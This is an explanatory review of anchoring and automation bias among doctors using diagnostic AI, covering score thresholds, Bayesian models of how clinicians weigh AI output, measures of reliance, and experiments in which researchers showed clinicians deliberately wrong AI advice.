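# Anchoring and Over-Reliance on AI in Medical Diagnosis

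## Anchoring, automation bias and the ways doctors work with diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a medical image or a patient's record to estimate how likely a disease is. A doctor usually sees the estimate and then makes the diagnosis. Doctors tend to move towards the software's answer, which helps when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong and the doctor would have been right alone. Two ideas from psychology describe this harm. Anchoring means giving too much weight to a value or answer seen early and adjusting too little away from it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

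Suppose a radiologist at a screening clinic sees a small mass with an irregular outline on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Radiologists grade such findings using the American College of Radiology's (ACR) Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), and she is inclined towards category 4, "suspicious". An AI system displays category 2, "benign", beside the image. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) pairs category 2 with an essentially 0% likelihood of cancer and a return to routine screening. Category 4 covers likelihoods from 2% up to 95% and calls for a tissue diagnosis, in practice usually a needle biopsy.

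Suppose the mass is a cancer. If the radiologist stays with category 4, the biopsy will probably find it. If she looks again, decides that the outline is smoother than she thought and changes it to category 2, the woman won't be screened again until the next round, two years later in many European programmes. Nobody reading the file later will know that the radiologist was right the first time. This case is invented, but in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues put real radiologists in much the same position by deliberately showing them wrong categories.

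### From score to label

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, computes a score and uses it to choose the category shown on the screen. The chest X-ray program in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* produces a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities, such as nodules, pneumonia-like consolidation and air around the lung. It has no score for "normal", so the researchers constructed one by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. They counted the X-ray as normal if the result passed a threshold.

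The label depends on where someone sets that threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* used a cut-off of 23, so a mammogram scoring 23 was flagged and one scoring 22 was not. The skin-cancer camera in *Implementation of artificial intelligence for the detection of cutaneous melanoma* scores moles from 0 to 1, and its manufacturer treats scores of 0.50 or higher as suspicious. Moles scoring 0.51 and 0.99 therefore get the same label, and a doctor who sees only that label cannot tell which result was borderline.

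A diagnostic program's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the program catches more disease but also produces more false alarms. Prevalence is the share of the people examined who have the disease, and it depends on the clinic's patients rather than the program.

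Prevalence shapes what a doctor gets used to more than sensitivity or specificity does. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, give 0.5% as the typical prevalence for European programmes that invite women every two years. At that rate, 50 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. An AI tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 45 of them, along with 995 of the 9,950 healthy women. Only about 4% of its 1,040 flags would be right, but it would be right about all but five of the 8,960 mammograms it cleared. A radiologist using it would have good reason to relax over a cleared mammogram and would get almost no practice at catching the five missed cancers. In a referral clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, 69% of the same tool's flags would be right. Habits that doctors form in one setting may therefore not carry over to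 another, and this includes habits formed in experiments where researchers have added extra cancers.

### Two ideas with separate histories

The concept of anchoring comes from laboratory psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described how people estimate an unknown quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and observed that "adjustments are typically insufficient". To demonstrate this, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

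People can also anchor on their own initial judgements. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that students had time for a few multiplications and guessed upwards from there. Similarly, a doctor who reads an image before consulting the AI already has her own impression as an anchor, and she may adjust too little towards the AI's answer when it is right.

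Unlike the wheel's worthless number, the answer from a diagnostic program that is right most of the time is evidence, and a sensible doctor would move some way towards it. Anchoring in diagnosis therefore has to mean moving too far towards the program's answer, or too little back from it, and deciding how far is too far requires a theory. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat the AI's decision as the anchor and suggest that it limits the doctor's exploration of alternative hypotheses. Adjusting takes effort, and people tend to stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. The radiologist who starts from "benign" has to find reasons to move away from it, and may stop looking if it seems plausible.

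The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA's Ames Research Center to study pilots and their automated aids. The aviation industry had automated flight to reduce human error, but they suspected that the aids were also creating a new kind of error. Their 1998 paper with colleagues, *Automation Bias*, defined the bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong machine output, either without checking it or despite contrary signs.

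Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, illustrate omission and commission errors with examples from aviation. A pilot makes an omission error if the aircraft drifts from its altitude, the autopilot gives no alert, and the pilot overlooks an altimeter that shows the drift. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, and a pilot who followed it would make a commission error. In the mammography case, the radiologist makes a commission error if she signs category 2 because the screen shows category 2. If the program had instead left the mass unmarked and she had passed over it for that reason, she would have made an omission error.

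In Skitka's laboratory experiment, students flew simulated flights with a monitoring aid that failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges was wrong by the rules of the task. Doctors seldom have a source they know to be accurate, which makes these errors harder to identify in medicine. The radiologist's contrary evidence is a grey shape that she might be misreading, and she may learn the correct answer only from a biopsy, which a category 2 rating makes unlikely.

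Anchoring and automation bias overlap, and researchers classify them differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, treats anchoring as a facet of automation bias, particularly when a doctor fails to adjust away from a faulty output or reverses a correct judgement after seeing one. Rastogi and colleagues separate anchoring from misplaced trust, arguing that it has a different mechanism and so needs different remedies. There is a good case for separating them. Anchoring can happen without a machine, through a referral letter or a colleague's remark. It also depends on what the doctor sees first, whereas a doctor who thinks highly of the software can defer to it even when its answer comes last. More time or a different order might reduce anchoring, while a doctor who trusts the software too much needs to know how often and where it fails.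 However, most studies observe only that a doctor changed an assessment, for example from category 4 to category 2, which either explanation would fit.

### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means following a machine when the person would have done better not to. The clearest example is what researchers call a negative consultation, in which a doctor changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice, as the radiologist who abandons category 4 does.

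Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, which they regard as deference, a transfer of authority to the system, the person has considered that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, since evidence that nobody has time to examine is not really within reach. In a busy radiology department, that exclusion could cover many errors.

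They also consider an objection to the strong form. A doctor who is unsure of herself and knows that the program has a good record may be rational to defer to it, in which case "bias" is the wrong word. They answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, regardless of how confident the user feels. This is sound, but it means that one bad outcome cannot show that trust was excessive. A doctor who always follows a program that performs better than she does will sometimes make an error she would otherwise have avoided, but her policy may still be right over many patients. To call it a mistake, one has to know how she and the program perform on the same kind of case, and whether she could have told the bad advice from the good.

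Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice. Suppose the program had correctly displayed category 4 for a cancer, but the radiologist saw little of concern and signed category 2. Jovchevski and colleagues note that engineers have called this failure disuse, and that newer work uses the term algorithm aversion for the habit of discounting an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Economists who study radiologists use the term automation neglect for giving the machine's signal too little weight relative to one's own. The same doctor can over-rely on the machine and neglect it on the same day. Any remedy that only makes doctors more suspicious of the machine will prevent some negative consultations but also cause doctors to miss some cancers that the machine had found.

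### Where the machine's answer enters the work

How a wrong AI output reaches a doctor depends on how the clinic organizes image reading. Breast screening programs have tried the most arrangements, partly because many countries already use double reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that single reading is mainly an American practice, and that elsewhere two readers review each mammogram separately and an arbitration panel settles disagreements.

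In the simplest arrangement, the AI shows marks, heat maps or a score with the image, and the doctor alone decides. The eye department at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark uses such a system to screen diabetic patients for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system outlines lesions on the retinal photograph. A wrong mark can sway the doctor before she has formed her own view, and she may stop searching too early if a mark is missing. The Aalborg system covers only diabetic retinopathy, so it may leave an eye with glaucoma or a tumour unmarked, and the doctor has to remember that an unmarked image doesn't rule out either.

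A clinic can instead withhold the AI's output until the doctor has given a reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the British GEMINI study, in which neither the two initial readers nor the third, who settled their disagreements, could see the AI's opinion. Two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's regions of interest in front of them only if the earlier readers had decided against recalling the woman for further tests and the AI had given a recall opinion. A wrong output could therefore sway doctors only at this later review, and only towards a needless recall, so it could not lead them to dismiss a cancer that the first readers had found. A single doctor who gives a reading, then sees the output and may revise in either direction, lacks that protection and has only her own first reading to weigh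 against the program's.

In a variant, the AI replaces the second reader. Under one of the schemes in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025), the first radiologist's reading stands if the AI agrees, and a second human reads the case if they disagree. The first radiologist can work without seeing the AI's output. The risks are instead that the second human may guess which reading came from the AI, and that no one else reviews the case when the first radiologist and the AI make the same mistake.

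AI can also sort the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a doctor. It may move examinations that seem urgent to the front, or determine how many doctors read each one. Sossavi and colleagues describe how MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, used AI scores to assign readers. Two radiologists read each mammogram with the top score of 10, and one read each mammogram scoring 1 to 9, with the program's marks visible from score 8 upwards. A human still reads every image, but a radiologist who knows she is working through the low-risk pile expects to find nothing, and she is the only reader of a cancer with a wrongly low score. In a queue sorted by urgency, the same error also makes the patient wait longer.

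Finally, the AI may decide some cases alone. The technical literature calls this deferral when the program decides the cases it is fit to decide and passes the rest to a human. Sossavi and colleagues include a Danish simulation that used two thresholds on a commercial score. The program cleared mammograms scoring below 5 without a human reading and recalled women whose mammograms scored above 9.989, while two radiologists read the rest. When the program wrongly clears a mammogram, it has not biased a doctor's reading, but no doctor is there to catch the error. Its influence on the middle cases is subtler, because a doctor who knows the rule also knows that the program did not clear the patient, and may take that as a hint of disease.

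*ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), the current recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, treats AI as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may accept or overrule without giving a reason in the report. A radiologist who has studied an irregular mass and one who has copied the AI's category can therefore submit identical reports, so the report alone doesn't show whether the radiologist checked the AI's finding or only signed off on it.

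## Theory: how a machine's answer shifts a doctor's judgement

How far a doctor should move towards a program's answer depends on what she already believes about the patient and how much new information the answer adds. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the exact amount. Most formal accounts of over-reliance describe how people depart from that amount.

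### The updating formula

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 20% gives it odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the program's answer. It is how many times more often the program gives that answer for patients with the disease than for patients without it. A program with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags 85% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 85/15, or 5.67. Multiplying the doctor's odds by 5.67 gives new odds of 1.42, a probability of about 59%. If the program had not flagged the case, the ratio would have been 15/85 and her estimate would have dropped from 20% to about 4%.

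Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, and each part of the sum can then carry a weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a form that goes back to the economist David Grether:

posterior log-odds = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + d × (the doctor's own log-odds)

"Posterior" is the doctor's belief after seeing the AI output. With b and d both equal to 1 and the correct likelihood ratio, the formula is Bayes' rule and gives the 59% above. A doctor with b = 1.5 treats the flag as stronger evidence than it is and arrives at about 77%. A doctor with b = 0.5 underweights the flag and arrives at 37%. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d.

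They compare b with d, and not simply with 1, because a doctor can also rely too much on a machine by giving too little weight to her own estimate. If b = 0.8 and d = 0.5, she gives the flag less than its full weight but still ends at 67%, because she gives her own estimate even less. If b = 1 and d = 0, she ignores her own estimate and reports the program's accuracy, 85%, as the patient's risk. This mistake is closely related to what psychologists call base rate neglect. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, note that physicians asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer have often given the test's sensitivity instead.

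Rastogi and colleagues built a similar model for AI-assisted decisions in general. It multiplies a term for the data the person sees, a term for the AI output and a term for the person's prior belief, each raised to its own power. Taking logarithms turns the powers into weights, and the weight on the AI output corresponds to b. The doctor's own log-odds already combine her prior belief with what she sees in the image, so d covers the other two weights. Separate weights can represent a doctor who clings to her first suspicion whatever the image shows. She has a high weight on the prior, which Rastogi and colleagues class as confirmation bias.

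Their criterion for anchoring is an exponent above 1 on the AI output, with correspondingly less weight on everything else. The doctor with b = 0.8 and d = 0.5 doesn't meet it, although she has moved further towards the machine than Bayes' rule allows. The economists would detect this by comparing b with d.

A shift in belief matters to the patient only if it changes what the doctor does. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the doctor acts, for instance by ordering a biopsy, when her estimate of the odds that the patient has the disease exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If she thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, she acts when the odds are above one half, a probability of 33%.

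If a doctor weighs her own evidence properly, reads the likelihood ratio correctly and errs only by giving the AI too little weight, her belief moves in the right direction and never goes too far. Whenever the AI changes her decision, Bayes' rule would therefore have changed it too. Wrong flags may still harm individual patients, but on the evidence available her decisions are never worse with the AI than without it, although she doesn't get its full benefit.

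Over-weighting has no such safeguard. A doctor whose initial estimate is 5% should raise it to 23% after the flag and not order a biopsy. With b = 1.5, she raises it to 42% and orders a biopsy that the evidence didn't justify. The harm comes from AI signals of moderate strength, because a very strong signal would also change the decision of a doctor who weighted it correctly.

### Double counting

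The calculation so far assumes that the doctor and the program use separate evidence, but in image reading they usually use the same image. Suppose the doctor's 20% estimate already rests on a faint shadow in the lung, and the program flagged the X-ray because of that shadow. Across all patients, the flag is 5.67 times as common among the sick as among the healthy. But among patients in whom a doctor can see such a shadow, the program might flag 90% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. The flag would then be only 1.5 times as common among the sick, so the doctor's estimate should rise from 20% to about 27%.

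A doctor who multiplies by 5.67 still arrives at 59%. Her b and d are both 1, so she has neither automation bias nor automation neglect, but she has counted the same shadow twice. At a threshold of 33%, she now orders a biopsy that she would rightly not have ordered without the program. Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal dependence neglect. It is easy to make because the sensitivity and specificity in a product's documentation describe the program by itself. She needs to know how much the flag adds for a doctor who has already looked at the image, and nobody publishes that figure.

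Double counting can even move a doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a doctor sees a dense shadow on an image before a program displays a 30% probability of disease. On its own, 30% points towards disease because it is above the 10% base rate. But if the program usually displays 70% for a shadow that dense, a reading of 30% suggests that something else in the image counts against disease, and she should lower her estimate. If she treats the 30% as independent of the shadow, she raises her estimate instead.

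Under-weighting and double counting can also offset each other. In the lung example, a doctor who double counts but uses b = 0.23 reaches the correct 27%. The low weight doesn't always correct for double counting, however, because the overlap varies from patient to patient. When the program has found something she overlooked, the full ratio of 5.67 applies and the right answer is 59%, but she still arrives at 27%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists combine the two errors in roughly this way, with b at about 0.25.

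Rastogi and colleagues' model can't represent this mistake. For both the rational and the biased decision-maker, it assumes that people perceive the data and the AI output independently, given the decision. That may be tolerable when the human and the machine draw on different facts. When both read the same X-ray, the assumption rules out the error by definition, so a doctor who double counts would look either perfectly rational or anchored, depending on what she did with b.

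### Why adjustment might stop early

The formula measures how far a doctor's judgement moves but doesn't explain why. One proposed explanation is that thinking takes time. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, models estimation as a chain of small steps. Each step randomly changes the current estimate and tends to keep whichever of the old and new values is more plausible. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes time, so the model uses the number of steps that minimizes the combined expected penalty for time and error. That number is very small, so the final estimate still leans towards the starting point.

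Lieder calls this account resource-rational. It differs from the older idea that people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible answer, because here the stakes determine in advance how much adjusting is worthwhile. The account therefore predicts that people will adjust less when time is more valuable and more when errors are more serious.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested them in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* by asking people recruited online to predict when a commuter would leave on a bus that often ran late. Depending on the round, participants lost points for slow answers, inaccurate answers, both or neither. In one experiment, they first had to say whether the departure would come before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor. Their predictions then moved 37.2% of the way from the anchor to the correct answer when there was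 no time penalty, and 28.2% when there was one. In rounds without a time penalty, penalizing errors raised the share from 30.0% to 44.4%. When participants started from their own guesses, a time penalty reduced the adjustment more sharply, from 50.7% to 31.0%.

A radiologist with a long worklist is short of time. If the AI's category is on the screen when she opens the case, the account predicts that hurry will leave her closer to it. If she reads the images first, hurry should leave her closer to her own first impression. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a sampling model that produces both outcomes. When sampling stops too soon, the model leans towards an external anchor if it began there, and repeats the person's previous belief if it began from that. Stopping early could therefore produce over-reliance on the AI in one clinic and neglect of its good advice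 in another, even with the same doctors and software.

The evidence for the effort account is mixed. Lieder's review of earlier experiments cites findings that time pressure, mental load and alcohol all shrink people's adjustments. But paying people to be accurate has mostly failed to weaken anchors that someone else supplies, such as an AI's answer. Later experiments suggested that payment does help when people know which way to adjust. A radiologist might therefore find it easier to correct a wrong "benign", which can only be adjusted upwards, than a wrong figure of 40%, which could be too high or too low.

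*Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports another awkward result, that grogginess after waking at night did not increase anchoring. If adjustment is hard mental work, it should have. Doctors on call make many decisions in that state, so researchers need to test whether tiredness or haste increases anchoring on a diagnostic program, using the diagnostic task itself, rather than assume that it does.

### Measuring the shift

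When a diagnosis is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist judges that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI displays 50%, and she settles on 35%. She has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the AI's figure, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it fully.

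Rosbach and colleagues list several defects of the measure. If the pathologist moves away from the AI's estimate, to 15%, her weight is negative, and if she overshoots to 60%, it is 1.33. Many researchers clip such values to 0 and 1, which can hide the size of the effect. The formula also divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a pathologist who starts at 49%, sees 50% and ends at 52% has a weight of 3.

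A normalized version divides the distance the estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left between the final estimate and the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not show the direction of movement. If the first estimate is 20% and the advice is 50%, a final answer of 44% scores 0.8, and so does an overshoot to 60%. A small step towards the advice, to 26%, scores 0.2, as does a retreat from it to 10%.

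Researchers can instead fit a regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice, and read the two coefficients as weights. This method handles awkward individual values. But when the doctor and the program rely on the same information, which also creates the risk of double counting, their estimates rise and fall together and the regression can't reliably separate the two weights.

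None of these versions shows how much weight the doctor should have given the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, though people on average move only about 30% of the way. They also cite a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk with AI had a mean weight of about 0.54, which they take to suggest moderate anchoring. That reading depends on how accurate the AI was compared with the doctors. Moving halfway is right if the two are equally accurate and independent. If the AI's typical error is half the doctor's, the best weighted average gives the AI's estimate 80% of the weight, and doctors who move 54% of the way are using it too little.

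Yes-or-no diagnoses have no distance to measure, so researchers count changed answers. Following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, von Felten and colleagues set out four outcomes. When the first answer is right and the advice wrong, a person can keep the answer (correct self-reliance) or change it (over-reliance, called negative consultation in the medical literature). When the first answer is wrong and the advice right, the person can change it (correct AI reliance) or keep it (incorrect self-reliance). If the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can't infer reliance, since the person may simply have had the same opinion. The agreement rate, which Rastogi and colleagues use to measure anchoring, has the same weakness. It rises when people give the AI more weight, but also when the AI is right more often, and Rastogi and colleagues accept that the measure needs cases in which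 the person has reason to disagree.

The negative consultation rate depends on its denominator. Rosbach and colleagues divide negative consultations by all AI-assisted assessments. Suppose a doctor makes 1,000 readings with a program that errs in 100 of them. Her own first answer was right in 80 of those 100, and in 40 of the 80 she switches to the program's wrong answer. Their method gives a rate of 4%, while dividing by the 80 cases in which she could have made this mistake gives 50%. A hospital can use the lower figure to estimate how often the problem will occur, while the higher one measures how well the doctor resists bad advice. Neither figure counts the wrong first answers that she corrected thanks to the program.

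### When following the machine is reasonable

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to describing reliance on AI advice as anchoring bias. He criticises a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which online participants predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and the training examples matched that figure, but the answers shown in the first test were right only 58% of the time. Collins argues that participants who followed wrong answers acted sensibly given the information they had. He would treat the AI's answer as the starting point of a Bayesian calculation, backed by a strong and credible claim about its accuracy. To avoid all harm from the wrong answers, participants would have had to ignore the AI completely in exactly those cases, without knowing which cases they were.

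A doctor can give up correct answers for wrong advice without being biased. If someone who is right 65% of the time alone consults an adviser who is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 40 of every 100 yes-or-no questions. The adviser will be right in about 30 of those. Unless she can tell good advice from bad, her best policy is to accept the adviser's answer every time. She will then abandon a correct answer in about 10 cases out of 100, a negative consultation rate of 10%. Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. Rates in that range are therefore compatible with rational doctors, and showing bias requires further evidence.

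Even anchoring on a number from a wheel of fortune is less clearly irrational than it looks. Lieder points out that when someone asks in ordinary conversation whether a quantity is above or below some figure, it is reasonable to treat the figure as a clue.

Collins also argues that anchoring too little is the more common problem. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This part of his case is weaker, because a team can fall short of its better member when people overrule good advice or when they accept bad advice, and the average doesn't separate the two. Diagnosis also differs from the statistical forecasting tasks he has in mind, since a doctor often knows things about the patient that the program doesn't. He is still right that following advice that turns out to be wrong shouldn't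 be labelled a bias for that reason alone, even though it may injure a patient.

To show bias, a study needs a standard of what a rational person would have done with the same information. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that participants must be able to learn how common each outcome is, how the AI's output relates to the truth, and how their answers will be scored. Researchers should then compare each choice with the best response to that information, not with what turned out to be true. Someone who takes an umbrella because a reliable forecast predicted rain has chosen well even if it stays dry. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one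 condition, for a rational person to identify the best response.

For a radiology experiment, the list would include the share of test cases that are cancers, the program's error rates at the threshold in use (or enough solved examples to learn them from), and the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm. Leaving one out can make radiologists appear biased when they aren't. A screening radiologist who is used to 5 cancers in 1,000 mammograms, and doesn't know that a third of the study's cases are cancers, will seem far too trusting when the program clears an image, even though the same trust might be correct in her own clinic.

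Researchers also need to record the doctor's probability for the same patient with and without the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues argue. They then need to measure how often disease is present given both the doctor's unaided estimate and the program's output. Only this frequency shows how much the program adds to what the doctor has already seen. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish over-weighting from double counting, or either from sound judgement. Paired readings need care because a doctor may remember the first reading during the second, or change her mind on a second look even without the AI.

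These measurements would show whether a doctor moved too far, but not whether anchoring or misplaced trust was the cause. To separate the two, researchers can keep the information the same and change only its order or the time available. The correct answer is the same whether the AI's category appears before or after the doctor's own reading, so a doctor whose final diagnosis depends on the order is making a mistake that trust in the program cannot justify. Researchers can also change the program's stated accuracy. Reasonable deference should rise and fall with that accuracy, while the effect of a pure anchor should stay the same.

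Experiments with planted errors rarely separate these possibilities. If researchers describe a program as highly accurate and then make it wrong in a large share of cases, a doctor who follows it is partly relying on their description. Such an experiment can still measure how much harm a faulty program would do before its users noticed, which a hospital would want to know whether or not the doctors had reasoned well.

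## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

The most direct way to test whether doctors follow bad advice is to take cases with known answers, show doctors a diagnosis for each that supposedly comes from an AI, and make some of those diagnoses wrong on purpose. Planting errors lets researchers use far fewer cases. A program that errs in 5% of cases would need 240 cases to produce 12 mistakes, and few radiologists will read 240 images for a study. Researchers can also choose mistakes that a competent doctor ought to catch.

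Comparing wrong advice with no advice shows how much harm the wrong advice did. The difference is larger when wrong advice is compared with right advice, because it then also includes the benefit of the right advice.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

The best-known of these experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues, compared wrong advice with right advice. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. Its interface, pictured in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), looked like a real product and had a heat map that users could switch off. The first ten suggested categories were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

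Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists dropped from 81.3% to 24.8%. The most experienced group, who according to RSNA had more than 15 years of practice on average, dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, a typical inexperienced radiologist got two or three right, and a typical radiologist in the most experienced group got five or six.

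The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, and experience made a visible difference only when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that checked its radiologists' accuracy while the software was working well would learn little about which of them could handle its errors.

The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to accept a category that was too high. Their average score on the researchers' measure of bias for such errors was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the most experienced. Some of this may be caution, since a beginner who thinks a missed cancer is far worse than a needless biopsy has a reason to accept a more worrying category even if she doubts it. The experiment did not distinguish such caution from deference to the AI.

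The study also did not include a round of unaided reading. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 75% of the time alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 55 points and the right ones raised it by 5. If they would have been right only half the time, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and the right ones raised it by about the same amount. The published accuracies fit either case. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions could also have been harder than the other 28, in which case part of the drop had nothing to do with the advice.

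A wrong category also matters more for some patients than for others. Confusing category 2 with 4 would change a woman's next appointment. Confusing 4 with 5 also counts as an error in the experiment, but it wouldn't change the appointment because both categories lead to a biopsy.

### A model trained on the wrong cue

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured how well clinicians performed without AI. In a web survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states assessed short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case gave symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians separately judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory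 failure.

The clinicians saw two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that assigned a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. This kind of error is more realistic than a wrong label on an arbitrary image, because models do pick up misleading shortcuts from their training data and then make the same error every time they see the same sort of patient.

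Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' assessments were correct. The standard model's predictions raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model's lowered it by 11.3. According to The Hospitalist, most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have.

About half the participants, 226 of the 457, also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. The standard model's heat maps usually covered the relevant part of the lung, while those for the model that relied on age highlighted the bones, which lose density in old people and have no bearing on pneumonia. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and discard the prediction. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points in this group. That was 2.3 points less than in the group without explanations, but the difference could easily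 have been due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may therefore have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

In the University of Michigan article, Jabbour explains the failure by saying that a clinician has to understand both what a heat map is for and what the particular one shows. The participants were generalists who treat inpatients. Radiologists might have recognized sooner that a pneumonia detector should not be relying on the collarbones.

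Without explanations, clinicians gained 2.9 points with the standard model and lost 11.3 with the biased one, so they come out behind once biased predictions make up more than about a fifth of their cases. With explanations, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss 9.1, which raises the break-even share to about a third. In the survey the share was half, so the participants were bound to look worse off than they would be with a model that fails for only a small group of patients, though those patients would still bear the whole loss.

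The unaided baseline rests on only two cases, which always came first, so practice or fatigue could have shifted the later results a little. Neither would easily produce a 14-point gap between the standard and the biased predictions.

### Trained doctors and a persuasive text

Unlike a BI-RADS category shown on a screen, a diagnosis from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, comes with reasons that a doctor can check or find persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors recruited from medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically.

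Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult both conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Half the physicians, assigned at random, could see the unaltered recommendations. The other half could see a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Reading the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of participants in each group read them.

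Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnostic reasoning. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

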